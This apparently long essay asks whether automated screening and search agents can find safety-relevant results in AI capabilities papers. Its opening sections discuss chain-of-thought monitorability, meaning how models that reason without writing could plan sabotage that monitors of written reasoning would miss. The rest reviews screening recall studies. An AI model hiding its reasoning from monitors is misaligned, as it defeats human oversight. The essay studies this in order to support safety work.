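OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) measures how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what appears in their written reasoning. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's design also improved it. Later stages of training could give models more control over what they wrote.

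The ability to reason without writing matters because monitoring works best when a model needs to write to think. If a model can't plan a complicated act of sabotage without notes, someone who reads the notes has a good chance of discovering the plan, but a model that can plan internally might leave nothing suspicious to read. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they get more intelligent, though it calls its two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability.

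The weakest step in this argument is the claim that more unwritten reasoning makes monitoring worse. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) studied models that reason in internal numerical states, which costs less to run but leaves no text to read. These models are real counterparts to the invented *Faster Answers through Hidden Reasoning*. The researchers tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint to answer mathematics problems and other questions. Success depended more on the task, and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals, than on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. A company that can look inside its own models may therefore lose less of its ability to monitor them than the OpenAI study suggests. But outsiders who see only the text can't look inside, and detecting the use of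 a hint may be easier than detecting a plan to cause harm.

Twelve days after the monitoring study, OpenAI released the perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards. He wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to publish the figures because they give competitors a clearer view of its position. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders could not have calculated this before OpenAI released the data.

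Together, the two publications suggest that unwritten reasoning may now be improving much faster than it did before 2026. That would matter to anyone planning to rely on written reasoning for the next few years. But the test text was a fairly small sample of OpenAI's own code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. The blog's author doubts this but notes that perplexity measures only pretraining and so misses at least half of what makes a model capable.

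### Would the title and abstract reveal it?

The monitoring study is easy to recognise as safety research, but a publication that reports only the progress in pretraining is harder to recognise as relevant to safety. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses the same OpenAI figures as evidence that pretraining continues to improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), published on 5 December, explicitly connects pretraining progress with monitoring. The table shows what a reader would learn from each title and its short description.

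| Publication | What the title and description cover | Any mention of monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 November | How pretraining and other stages affect monitorability | Yes |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Perplexity as a measure of progress and a shared way to evaluate capabilities | No |
| Raschka, 22 November | Better prediction of code by newer models | No |
| draganover, 5 December | How perplexity relates to unwritten reasoning and monitoring | Yes |

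A person screening for research on monitoring would have had no reason to keep Raschka's article. They would have been more likely to keep Pachocki's, because OpenAI filed it under both research and safety and it opens by discussing safety standards. But those standards concern how fast companies should make models more capable, so a reader could correctly label the article as relevant to safety and still miss what it implies for monitoring. An ordinary pretraining paper, with no safety label and no proposal for standards, would probably be passed over as Raschka's article would.

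A person or model could read the full text of a pretraining paper and still miss its importance for safety, because the connection is in a different publication. A monitoring researcher learns little from a fall in perplexity without also knowing that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning. The relevance of such a paper is harder to recognize than that of the invented paper, whose appendix contained the safety-relevant result itself.

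A pretraining paper that reports the usual small drop in perplexity wouldn't change what anyone should do about safety, because researchers already expect it. One that reported an unusually large drop, or a design that let models do much more reasoning internally, might. Researchers who monitor new papers could search for those specific results instead of the word "safety", though AI tools might not recognise them reliably.

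In this example, people made the connection quickly. draganover published the post 25 days after the monitoring study and 13 days after Pachocki's article, and acknowledged that others had already discussed some of its ideas. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the study and the article both came from one of the most closely watched AI companies and Pachocki was an author of both. If a little-known university group had published the pretraining result, fewer people would have looked for its implications.

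A paper's relevance can also change after publication. Someone who screened pretraining papers before November 2026 might reasonably have rejected one that reported a large drop in perplexity, because the evidence connecting perplexity to unwritten reasoning was weaker then. To find that paper now, a researcher would have to screen the older literature again.

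## How accurately does automated screening find relevant papers?

To find safety-relevant results in the capabilities literature, researchers would have to screen thousands of papers, most of them irrelevant. Most careful tests of automated screening come from medicine, where researchers write *systematic reviews* that try to find and combine every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. Leaving out relevant studies can bias the answer, so reviewers put recall ahead of precision, because they can discard an irrelevant paper with some extra reading at the next stage but may never see a relevant one that they wrongly rejected.

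### How a validation study works

A validation study usually starts from a completed review, for which human reviewers set inclusion criteria, searched databases, screened titles and abstracts, and read the full text of the remaining papers. The researchers running the study give a model the same records and criteria without the reviewers' decisions, then compare its choices with those decisions to calculate its recall and precision.

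Accuracy figures depend on which human decisions count as correct. Suppose reviewers kept 300 papers after reading the abstracts and included 50 after reading the full texts. A model that kept the same 300 would have a precision of 100% against the first set of decisions but 17% against the second. Studies differ in which set they use, so their precision figures are hard to compare.

*Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compared seven papers that tested screening systems made of several components. To decide which papers the systems should have found, three used existing or ongoing reviews and four used their authors' own labels, in one case the judgement of a single expert. More people usually work on a published review, but its reference list may be in a model's training data, which would make the model's recall look better than it would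 be on a new topic.

### Ranking and direct judgement

There are two main ways to automate screening. In the older one, a reviewer labels some papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns which words and phrases distinguish them. The program ranks the unread papers by likely relevance, the reviewer reads and labels those at the top, and the program updates the ranking. ASReview, an open-source tool from Utrecht University, works this way. The reviewer still decides which papers are relevant, and saves time only by stopping before the end of the list.

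The newer method is to give a language model the criteria and ask it whether to keep each paper. This needs no labelled examples, so reviewers can start on a new topic immediately. They can raise recall by telling the model to keep papers when in doubt, or by asking it for a score and choosing a low cut-off. They can also combine the methods by training a language model on labelled examples. Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small language model on human decisions about more than 8,500 titles and abstracts from one review. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the model scored 81% higher than it had before this training.

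Comparisons of the two methods disagree. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* (2025) repeated the searches of six reviews. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each screened the papers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro settled their disagreements. At the title-and-abstract stage, the language models had a recall of 73%, compared with 58% for ASReview and 48% for Abstrackr, another tool that learns from labels. But a ranking tool's recall depends on how far down the list people read, so a single figure for ASReview reflects the stopping point as much as the ranking.

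Kwok, Wallbank and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated approaches to identifying clinical trials based on title and abstract* that simpler programs trained on labelled records had higher accuracy and precision than language models. They screened 10,793 new records for a database of physiotherapy trials. Two people working independently, with a third to settle disputes, judged 1,439 of the records relevant. Models from OpenAI, given the criteria and similar labelled examples through a programming interface, had a recall of 93% and a precision of 42%. At those rates, the models would miss about 100 relevant trials and people would have about 3,200 papers to check. The ordinary ChatGPT and Copilot websites had lower recall, at 88% and 87%.

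The difference between the studies may come from how many labelled records each had. Kwok and colleagues had 4,000, which would take about 50 hours to prepare, or 37% of the time people needed to screen the whole set by hand. That effort is worthwhile for a database that screens similar papers every month. Someone looking for safety-relevant results in papers that never mention safety would start with very few labelled examples, so direct judgement would probably be more practical at first.

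### The largest medical test

The largest of these tests, *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024), covers all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which has a reputation for careful methods. The researchers repeated the reviews' searches, obtained 119,691 records, and counted a record as relevant if the original reviewers had included it in the end. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B.

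Sanghera and colleagues first tried six prompts on a subset of 800 records. One prompt gave only the title, and the other five also gave the abstract and encouraged the model to include papers, to varying degrees. Three researchers screened the same 800 records. The team then ran five of the models, each with one chosen prompt, on the full set. In any row of the table, the best recall and the best precision may come from different models or people.

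| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best human results, 800 records | 0.775 | 0.911 |
| Best model results, 800 records | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| Five models, 119,691 records | 0.756 to 1.000 | 0.004 to 0.096 |
| Pairs that missed nothing, 800 records | 1.000 | up to 0.458 |

Precision fell sharply on the full set mainly because relevant papers were much rarer there. The subset contained all of the relevant records, about 271, and only 529 irrelevant ones, 23 from each review. Relevant records therefore made up about a third of the subset, but only about 0.2% of the full set. At a precision of 0.096, a reader has to check about ten papers that the screening kept to find one relevant paper, and at 0.004 about 250.

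The last row comes from *ensembles*, which combine the decisions of two screeners. Requiring both to accept a paper raises precision, while requiring only one raises recall. When only one had to accept, 66 pairs found every relevant paper in the subset. Of these, 60 paired two models and six paired a model with a person.

Combining screeners probably contributed little to this success. With a prompt that leaned heavily toward inclusion, GPT-3.5 already found every relevant paper alone, and a pair that keeps every paper either member selects can't miss anything that one of them finds. If two GPT-3.5 prompts missed nothing, pairing each with the three people and the 30 combinations of model and prompt from the other five models would give 66 perfect pairs, which matches the reported number. Even the best of these pairs, with a precision of 0.458 across the pooled records, would keep about 590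 of the 800, so a reader could skip only about a quarter of them.

The comparison with people also slightly favors the models, because the three researchers were less expert than the original reviewers. The original reviewers' recall is 100% by definition, since their decisions supplied the correct answers. Even so, recall between 0.756 and 1.000 across nearly 120,000 records is good evidence that language models can find most of the relevant papers in medicine. The range also shows how much recall depends on the model and prompt.

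### Results outside medicine

Automated screening performs much worse in software engineering than in surgery, and software engineering is the closer of the two to AI research. In *SESR-Eval* (2025), Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä assembled 34,528 records from 24 finished reviews and tested nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They scored the models against the reviewers' decisions after the title-and-abstract stage. The most expensive model cost less than $40 per review, so cost was not an obstacle.

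The study's thresholds for a useful model were recall above 95% and precision of about 50%, and no model came close to meeting both. GPT-4o found 66% of the relevant papers. Ministral 8B found nearly all of them, but its precision was 12%, which is the same as keeping every record, since 12% of the records were relevant. The models also rated each paper on a seven-point scale. As the cut-off rose, average recall fell from 100% to 23% and precision rose from 12% to 50%, so no cut-off met both thresholds.

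Results varied more between reviews than between models. In a later analysis that dropped the two weakest models and added two newer ones, the average share of relevant papers missed ranged from 34% to 62% across models and from 18% to 85% across reviews. A model's good result in one review is therefore weak evidence that it will do well in another.

Some of the reviews don't represent a real search well. In two of them every record was relevant, presumably because the published data left out the rejected papers. The models kept only 26% of the papers in one of these two, so its reviewers probably used knowledge that isn't in the criteria or abstracts. The larger reviews are more realistic. One on software design had 3,703 records, about 1% of them relevant, and the models' overall recall was 64% with a precision of 5%.

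### Newer models

In October 2026 the same team published a retest, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026), which compared eight newer models with seven of the older ones on a sample of 1,726 records. On average, the newer models missed 59% of the relevant papers and the older ones missed 49%. The table shows all eight newer models and, for comparison, two older ones.

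| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (old) | 64% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (old) | 58% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 57% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% | 61% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 60% |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 40% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 75% |
| GLM 5.1 | 33% | 71% |

Most of the new models seem to have become stricter rather than worse at judging papers. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest precision and the best odds of a correct decision, but it rejected many papers the reviewers had kept. A lower cut-off might recover some of them. Huotala and colleagues also ran six of the eight models at low reasoning effort to save money, because earlier tests had shown little benefit from more. The results therefore don't show the best these models could do, and companies have since released stronger ones.

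Rewriting the instructions raised recall only slightly. For seven difficult reviews, the team spelled out abbreviations in the criteria, split compound rules, and removed rules that nobody could check from an abstract. The models also agreed with one another on most decisions, which makes it less likely that one would find papers that another missed.

Some other tests of recent models are more favourable. Huotala and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Qiu and colleagues in which models tuned on one health-technology review found every relevant paper in later reviews and correctly rejected 86% to 93% of the rest. They also summarise a less encouraging study, in which GPT-5.1's recall on 1,000 Cochrane abstracts ranged from 32% to 72%. *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* (Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the GPT-5 Pro series comparable to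 people at screening abstracts but worse at screening full texts. Full-text screening matters for results like the one in the appendix of the invented paper *Faster Answers through Hidden Reasoning*, whose abstract gives no hint of it.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) may report the test most like a search for safety-relevant results, though its subject is far from AI. The review looked for research that treats people's gaze as socially meaningful. A paper that mentioned eye tracking could be irrelevant, while a relevant paper could study social communication without describing its subject that way. Screeners therefore had to judge what each paper was about, as they would when deciding whether a capabilities paper bears on safety.

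Of 1,131 records, 316 were relevant. GPT-5.4 found 82.6% of these when given the records in files of about 100, but only 66.8% when given them all at once. Gemini 3 showed a similar drop, from 77.2% to 66.1%. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* reports better results with large batches, especially for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a safe batch size probably depends on the model and the task.

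Repeating the GPT-5.4 run under the same conditions gave almost the same recall, 82.9%. But the two runs classified 94 records differently, and 29 relevant papers appeared in only one run, so comparing recall alone would make the method look more consistent than it is.

### When relevant papers are rare

A small environmental study shows how misleading accuracy becomes when few papers are relevant. *Validating Large Language Models for Title-Abstract Screening in Low-Prevalence Systematic Reviews* (2026) used 500 records, only eight of them relevant, from a review of urban green space and mental health in poorer countries.

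| Model | Relevant papers found (of 8) | False alarms (of 492) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8 | 70 | 86.0% |
| Mistral Large | 8 | 149 | 70.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 61 | 87.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 61 | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | 10 | 97.0% |

DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy but missed most of the relevant papers. It usually read the criteria too narrowly, for example by excluding papers on well-being because they were not strictly about mental health. Claude missed only one relevant paper, because it classified Serbia as a high-income country.

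Eight papers are too few to establish a model's recall. Although Gemini found all eight, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 67.6% to 100%. The researchers had also revised the prompt after seeing the models' output on the same 500 records, which may have improved the results a little. The thoracic surgery study shows how large such an effect might be. Its recall at the full-text stage rose from 87% to 98% after the team studied the missed papers, rewrote the prompt and accepted any paper the models kept in at least one of three runs.

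Low prevalence also means that even a good screen lets through many irrelevant papers for each relevant one. Suppose a screen with 95% recall and 85% specificity goes through 10,000 papers. The table compares the results when 200 of those papers are relevant and when only 10 are. The figures in the second column are averages, which is why they include half a paper.

| | 200 relevant | 10 relevant |
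|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers found | 190 | 9.5 |
| Relevant papers missed | 10 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 1,470 | about 1,499 |
| Papers kept | 1,660 | about 1,508 |
| Precision | 11.4% | 0.6% |

In the first case, a reader checks about nine kept papers to find each relevant one. In the second, the reader checks about 159, even though the screen's error rates are the same. The total amount of reading hardly changes, because nearly all the kept papers are false alarms.

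A second screen could check the papers the first one kept. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first screen's, it would cut the 1,470 false alarms to about 220 and raise precision to 45%. It would also lose nine or ten more relevant papers, lowering recall to about 90%. If the original set had 10 relevant papers, precision would still be only about 4%. Real screens tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain in precision would probably be smaller.

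### Human reviewers miss papers too

A recall of 95% should be judged against that of human screeners, who also miss relevant studies. Sanghera and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a single person screening abstracts found 87% of the relevant studies and two people found 97%. In the gaze study, an experienced lead reviewer found 82.9%, and a team of four trained students who divided the records found 82.3%. GPT-5.4's recall was about the same.

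Figalová and colleagues also calculated what pairs of screeners would find if either could save a paper.

| Screeners | Relevant papers found (of 316) | Papers kept (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 261 | 493 |
| GPT-5.4, run twice | 276 | 548 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 296 | 648 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 648 |
| Lead reviewer and student team | 310 | 647 |

A second screener helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. The two GPT-5.4 runs missed 55 and 54 relevant papers. They had 40 of these misses in common, compared with about nine expected if the misses had been independent. The lead reviewer missed 54 and GPT-5.4 missed 55, with only nine in common. A person and a model can therefore catch each other's misses almost as well as two sets of people can, while running the same model again adds much less.

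The human pair has an advantage in this comparison. Figalová and colleagues read the full text of a paper only if the lead reviewer, the student team, Gemini 3 or the first GPT-5.4 run had kept it, so a relevant paper that all four rejected was never counted. All four rejected 209 records. A later GPT-5.4 run picked out 13 of these, and two of the 13 seemed to deserve a full reading. The lead reviewer also made every final decision about relevance, which may have favoured papers that this reviewer had initially kept.

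Human error therefore affects the answers used to score the model as well as the comparison. For example, reviewers might find 100 of the 110 relevant papers in a literature, and a model might find 95 of those plus eight of the ten they missed. The model's measured recall would be 95%, but its true recall would be 94% (103 of 110). The study would also count the eight extra papers as false alarms. If the reviewers had instead included some irrelevant papers by mistake, a model that correctly rejected them would appear to have missed relevant ones.

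In the physiotherapy study, the two reviewers disagreed on 1,090 records, or about three for every four they finally judged relevant. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experienced staff agreed with the commercial AI tools about as well, at 0.42 to 0.48. A model could hardly agree with a reference standard much more closely than the people who produced it agree with each other.

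This is a good reason not to demand perfect recall from a machine, but a weaker reason to replace people with one. A model can repeat the same mistake across every paper it screens, while several reviewers tend to make different mistakes. In the gaze study, seven relevant papers were each kept by only one of the nine screens, always one done by a human.

### Why recall is hard to certify

Outside a validation study, nobody knows in advance which papers are relevant, so reviewers usually look for missed papers by reading a random sample of the rejected ones.

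Take the first case above, with 190 relevant papers found and 8,340 papers rejected. A reviewer reads 300 of the rejects and finds nothing relevant. If a share p of the rejects were relevant, the chance of this happening would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = about 0.99%

So with 95% confidence, up to about 0.99% of the 8,340 rejects could be relevant, or about 83 papers. Recall could then be as low as 190 ÷ (190 + 83), or about 70%. True recall in this example is 95%, but the reviewer can't tell that from the sample.

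With only 10 relevant papers, the same check is almost useless. Suppose the screen found nine and missed one. A sample of 300 containing no relevant papers would still be consistent with about 84 missed papers, so based on the check alone, recall could be as low as 10%.

A larger sample would help, but it would have to be very large. To show that recall is at least 95% in the first case, the reviewer would have to rule out 11 or more missed papers. That requires checking about 24% of the rejects, or roughly 2,000 papers, and finding no relevant ones. The screen's actual recall would also have to be above 95%, because a sample of that size would probably include two or three relevant papers if the rejects contained ten. Even if they contained only three, the chance of finding none would be less than half.

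Another check is to run the screen on papers already known to be relevant. A screen with a true recall of 95% would find all 59 of 59 such papers slightly less than 5% of the time, so finding all 59 is just enough to support a claim that recall is above 95%. At the environmental study's prevalence of 1.6%, someone would have to screen about 3,700 records by hand to collect that many. Gathering well-known papers would be quicker, but they are probably easier to find than the ones a reviewer worries about missing.

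### When to stop, and what official guidance asks for

With ranking tools, the same problem becomes deciding when to stop reading. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant papers in a row, such as 50. This rule is easy to follow but gives little assurance that no relevant papers remain. If 1% of the remaining papers were relevant and the papers were in random order, the next 50 would all be irrelevant about 60% of the time.

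Some reviewers first read a random sample to estimate how many relevant papers there are, then stop screening once they have found 95% of that number. The estimate is usually rough. In a literature of 10,000 papers with 200 relevant ones, a random sample of 500 should contain about ten of the relevant papers, but could easily contain six or fourteen. The reviewer would then estimate a total of 120 and stop far too early, or estimate 280 and never reach the target.

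A more reliable rule is to stop following the ranking at some point and sample the unread papers at random, using the calculation above. A good ranking makes the required sample smaller because it leaves fewer papers unread. If the reviewer has found 190 relevant papers and 3,000 are left, they can stop if a random sample of 24%, or about 715 papers instead of 2,000, contains no relevant ones. If the sample does contain relevant papers, the reviewer goes back to the ranking and samples again later, with a stricter test to allow for the repeated attempts.

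Official guidance permits automated screening but leaves people responsible for it. In a 2025 joint statement, four organisations that set standards for systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) accepted the use of AI where reviewers can show that it does not compromise the rigour of their work. They also asked reviewers to report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence said in 2024 that AI should add to human involvement, not replace it.

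These statements don't set a minimum recall. Researchers often aim for 95%, which the lead reviewer in the gaze study would have missed working alone. Showing that a tool works for the review at hand is the stricter requirement. Sanghera and colleagues recommend testing a tool in each subject before letting it reject papers unsupervised, and the large differences between software engineering reviews support this recommendation.

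Until a tool has passed such a test, they think it works best alongside a person, with a paper kept if either one selects it. The tool can then replace the second human reviewer and halve the human work of screening abstracts. Its mistakes add extra reading but never remove a paper that the person wanted to keep. However, someone still has to read every abstract, which is feasible for a review of a few thousand records but not for the whole capabilities literature.

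## Can AI tools find safety-relevant results?

A tool that searched the capabilities literature for safety-relevant results would have to reject most papers without a person checking them. Several groups already use AI to sort papers by their relevance to safety, either to count them or to help people choose what to read. But their tools mostly look for safety papers, which are easier to recognise than safety-relevant results.

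### Tools for finding safety papers

The table shows what each tool examines and how its builders checked it.

| Tool | What it examines | Reported check |
|---|---|---|
| ETO's classifier | Title, abstract, venue and year | Precision 73.1%, recall 79.8% |
| Count of three large conferences | Title and abstract | No accuracy figure |
| Silva and Oduro's screen | Title and abstract | A second model, with one person judging disagreements |
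| The Guardrail | Apparently the abstract | No accuracy figure |
| Database built with Claude | The papers themselves | No accuracy figure |

ETO did the most thorough validation. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. They then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly based on keywords or dates, to label a larger set automatically. They trained a simple statistical model on that larger set. On articles held back for testing, the model found 79.8% of the safety articles, and 73.1% of the articles it marked as safety research actually were.

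The two kinds of error partly cancel when counting articles. If these rates held for the roughly 56,000 safety articles in ETO's latest data, about 15,000 would be wrongly included and about 10,000 others would be missing. The true total would be about 51,000, fairly close to ETO's count. This doesn't help someone looking for papers to read, because a wrongly included article doesn't make up for a missing one.

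The rates may not hold for the whole literature. ETO took some of the labelled articles from safety-related conferences and workshops, where safety research is much more common than in AI research generally, where it makes up about 2.8% of articles. Precision is therefore probably lower in practice. About half of the 280 million articles in ETO's full corpus also have no abstract, though the share among AI articles may be lower. When other researchers independently labelled 256 of the labelled articles, they agreed with the original labels on only 75%. A model that copied one labeller perfectly would still disagree with another about a quarter of the time.

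Silva and Oduro checked their screen by running a second model, Gemma 4, on samples of the same papers. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics research, but on only 85% of decisions at the next stage, which cut the safety candidates from 3,172 to 2,182. Most papers pass that stage, so much of the agreement could be chance. The chance-corrected agreement was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

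One of the two authors then labelled the 131 cases in which the models disagreed. Thirty of these were about whether to keep a paper, and the author agreed with the study's model in only 12. In the other 18, the model had kept a paper that the author would have dropped, as expected given its instructions to keep doubtful papers. At the next stage, the author agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 disputes.

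This check gives no recall figure, because nobody read the papers that both models rejected. The sample included 200 of the roughly 61,000 papers that the study had rejected. Even if those 200 were a simple random sample, and someone had read them all and found nothing relevant, up to about 900 of the rejected papers could still have been safety or ethics research, at 95% confidence.

The people who counted safety papers at three large conferences adjusted the instructions they gave a language model until the results seemed fair by their own criteria. They also published the model's reasons for every decision, so anyone can look for mistakes. They found that language models are poor judges of relevance to existential risk. Models may also struggle to find safety-relevant results, since this requires judging what a finding implies and not just what a paper is about.

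The Guardrail uses Gemini 3 Flash to filter papers, and its builder asks readers to report any in the wrong category. But readers can't easily notice papers that the model rejected.

The database that a newcomer built with Claude has a similar problem. Its citation rule found about 8,000 papers, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about safety. Both steps exclude irrelevant papers at the risk of missing relevant ones. Readers soon noticed gaps, including two papers from Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research, and everything from the online journal Distill, but only because they already knew the missing papers.

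### Similar totals, different papers

Two tools can give the same estimate of how much safety research there is while selecting different papers. If each tool marks 100 of the same 1,000 papers as safety research, both give a share of 10%, even if only 40 papers are on both lists.

The two conference counts may be an example. From 2020 to 2025, safety's share of papers was 3.2% in the three-conference count and 3.1% in Silva and Oduro's larger collection. But adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, accounts for 13% of the safety papers in the three-conference count and 6% in Silva and Oduro's. The three-conference count also has 55 papers on tests for dangerous capabilities, compared with 11 in Silva and Oduro's. The topic figures differ partly because the collections cover different conferences and the three-conference figures include 2019 and 2026. The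 models may also have assigned different topics to some of the same papers.

A paper-by-paper comparison gives clearer evidence of disagreement. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Silva and Oduro's own screen classified 27.3% of these as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. The disagreement over the reliability papers comes from a difference in definition. According to Silva and Oduro, the general machine learning papers use safety words in another sense, such as "conservative" methods of learning from rewards. For ethics, the two teams agreed on 81.1% of 2,091 papers.

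This disagreement matters less to a funder who wants to know whether safety research is growing, because both counts rise steeply. It matters more to someone looking for papers to read, since about three quarters of the safety papers on one team's list would be missing from the other's.

### Why safety-relevant results are harder to find

These tools classify papers by their main subject. Under ETO's definition, a short discussion of safety doesn't qualify an article about something else, and an article that presents better benchmark scores as its main achievement is less likely to qualify. If an article's subject is unclear, the labellers leave it out. These rules are sensible for measuring a field, but they exclude many of the papers in which an unexpected safety-relevant result would appear.

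A tool could therefore find every safety paper and still miss every safety-relevant result in the capabilities literature. If it missed the appendix table in the invented paper *Faster Answers through Hidden Reasoning*, its measured recall wouldn't fall.

People would probably also agree less about which results are relevant to safety than about which papers are safety papers. Whether a finding should change what researchers do depends on what they already believe and which dangers they worry about. Someone who plans to monitor models by reading their reasoning would consider the table important, while someone who never trusted written reasoning might learn little from it.

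Reading the whole paper solves part of the problem. Models are fairly good at extracting facts from full texts if they know what to look for. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) found this in biology, in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*. They gave seven models 18 papers on how tightly calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle, along with detailed instructions from an expert. The models had to report the strength of binding and the conditions of each experiment, some of which appeared only in tables or figures.

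GPT-5.5 reported 95.7% of the expected facts correctly. Across all seven models, the binding figures were right about 99% of the time, but the models correctly identified the exact protein preparation each figure referred to in only 80.7% of cases. GPT-5.5 also returned 2.7 unrequested entries for each expected one, which someone would have to check.

With equally specific instructions, a model could probably find the 35% in the invented appendix. But someone would first have to decide that the match between a model's written steps and its computation was worth looking up. Safety researchers could write a list of such questions and have a model check every new paper for answers. This would help find results that people can anticipate, but it would help less with surprises or with papers whose importance depends on a later discovery, as with the link between pretraining and monitoring.

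### How much search agents find

Search agents' success at finding known relevant papers varied widely across tests from 2026, partly because some of the tasks were much harder than others.

Agents do best when the topic is narrow and clear. In one example from *ScholarQuest* (2026), agents had to find papers that use deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to summarise videos. PaperScout found all 11 known papers, nine in its first four searches and the other two by following citations. Two other agents found eight and seven.

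Covering a whole research area is harder. *TaxoBench* (2026) measured how many of the papers cited in experts' surveys AI agents could find, and the best of seven agents found 20.9%. In a second test, three newer agents found at most 25.1%, mainly by submitting longer lists with more irrelevant papers.

Someone looking for safety-relevant results often has a problem to solve rather than a topic to look up. *Inspire* (Ding, Shi et al., 2026) tested this kind of search. A language model described the problem each of 476 computer science papers addressed, without revealing the solution. Agents could search only papers that appeared more than three months before the original, and could submit up to ten of them. Ding and colleagues scored these submissions against the earlier papers that the original cited and built on.

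Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 21.5% of the relevant papers. It found at least one for 72.3% of the problems, but found three for only 32.1% of the problems that had three or more. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 35 calls to the search tools per problem, compared with 21 for Opus 5, but found only 12.0% of the papers. Agents may still improve a good deal. When Ding and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples of successful searches, the share of problems for which it saw no relevant paper fell from 56.1% to 29.4%.

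For *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked lead authors from 207 computer science projects to mark earlier papers that had advanced their work or could have done so, including some they hadn't known about at the time. They then measured how many of these papers each system ranked in its top 20, out of a collection of about 191,000.

| System | Useful papers in the top 20 |
|---|---|
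| Best embedding search | 48% |
| Best agent built on an older model | 42% |
| Best agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% |

Embedding search converts each text into a list of numbers and ranks papers by how close their numbers are to the question's. It did about as well as the agents without using one. Fable 5.1 may have had an advantage, because its training data could have included the finished projects.

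The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older agent. It searched with a different embedding model, which finds about 44% by itself, so the agent scored only two or three percentage points below its own search tool. The embedding model that found 48% also helped select the papers that the researchers judged, which may have biased the answers in its favour.

More worrying for safety researchers, the useful papers were no more similar to the question than the rejected ones. About half of the useful papers came from outside the project's subject area. A search for work on monitoring written reasoning could easily return many papers with the right vocabulary and miss a useful one about saving computation.

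Kim and colleagues also found that letting an agent read beyond the abstracts changed its recall by at most four percentage points. The researchers in this test were looking for useful ideas, which abstracts usually mention. Full texts would probably matter more for finding a result in an appendix.

As in the screening studies, the answer keys are imperfect. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that reference lists are incomplete and contain papers that authors cite for other reasons, such as to credit software, so the figures from *Inspire* and *TaxoBench* may be too low. The same paper describes an agent-like system that reads a whole paper and repeatedly follows references. This system found about ten times as much as ordinary keyword search, but the method is less promising for a capabilities paper with no citation links to safety research.

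Results also vary between runs. Romanov and colleagues asked agents to find the 19 papers behind their biology data. The best agent missed about half, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 37% in one run and 74% in another. Someone who runs a single search could therefore get an unusually poor result without knowing it.

### Different models choose the same papers

Once an agent has found relevant papers, it usually has to choose a few to recommend. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether different models choose the same ones.

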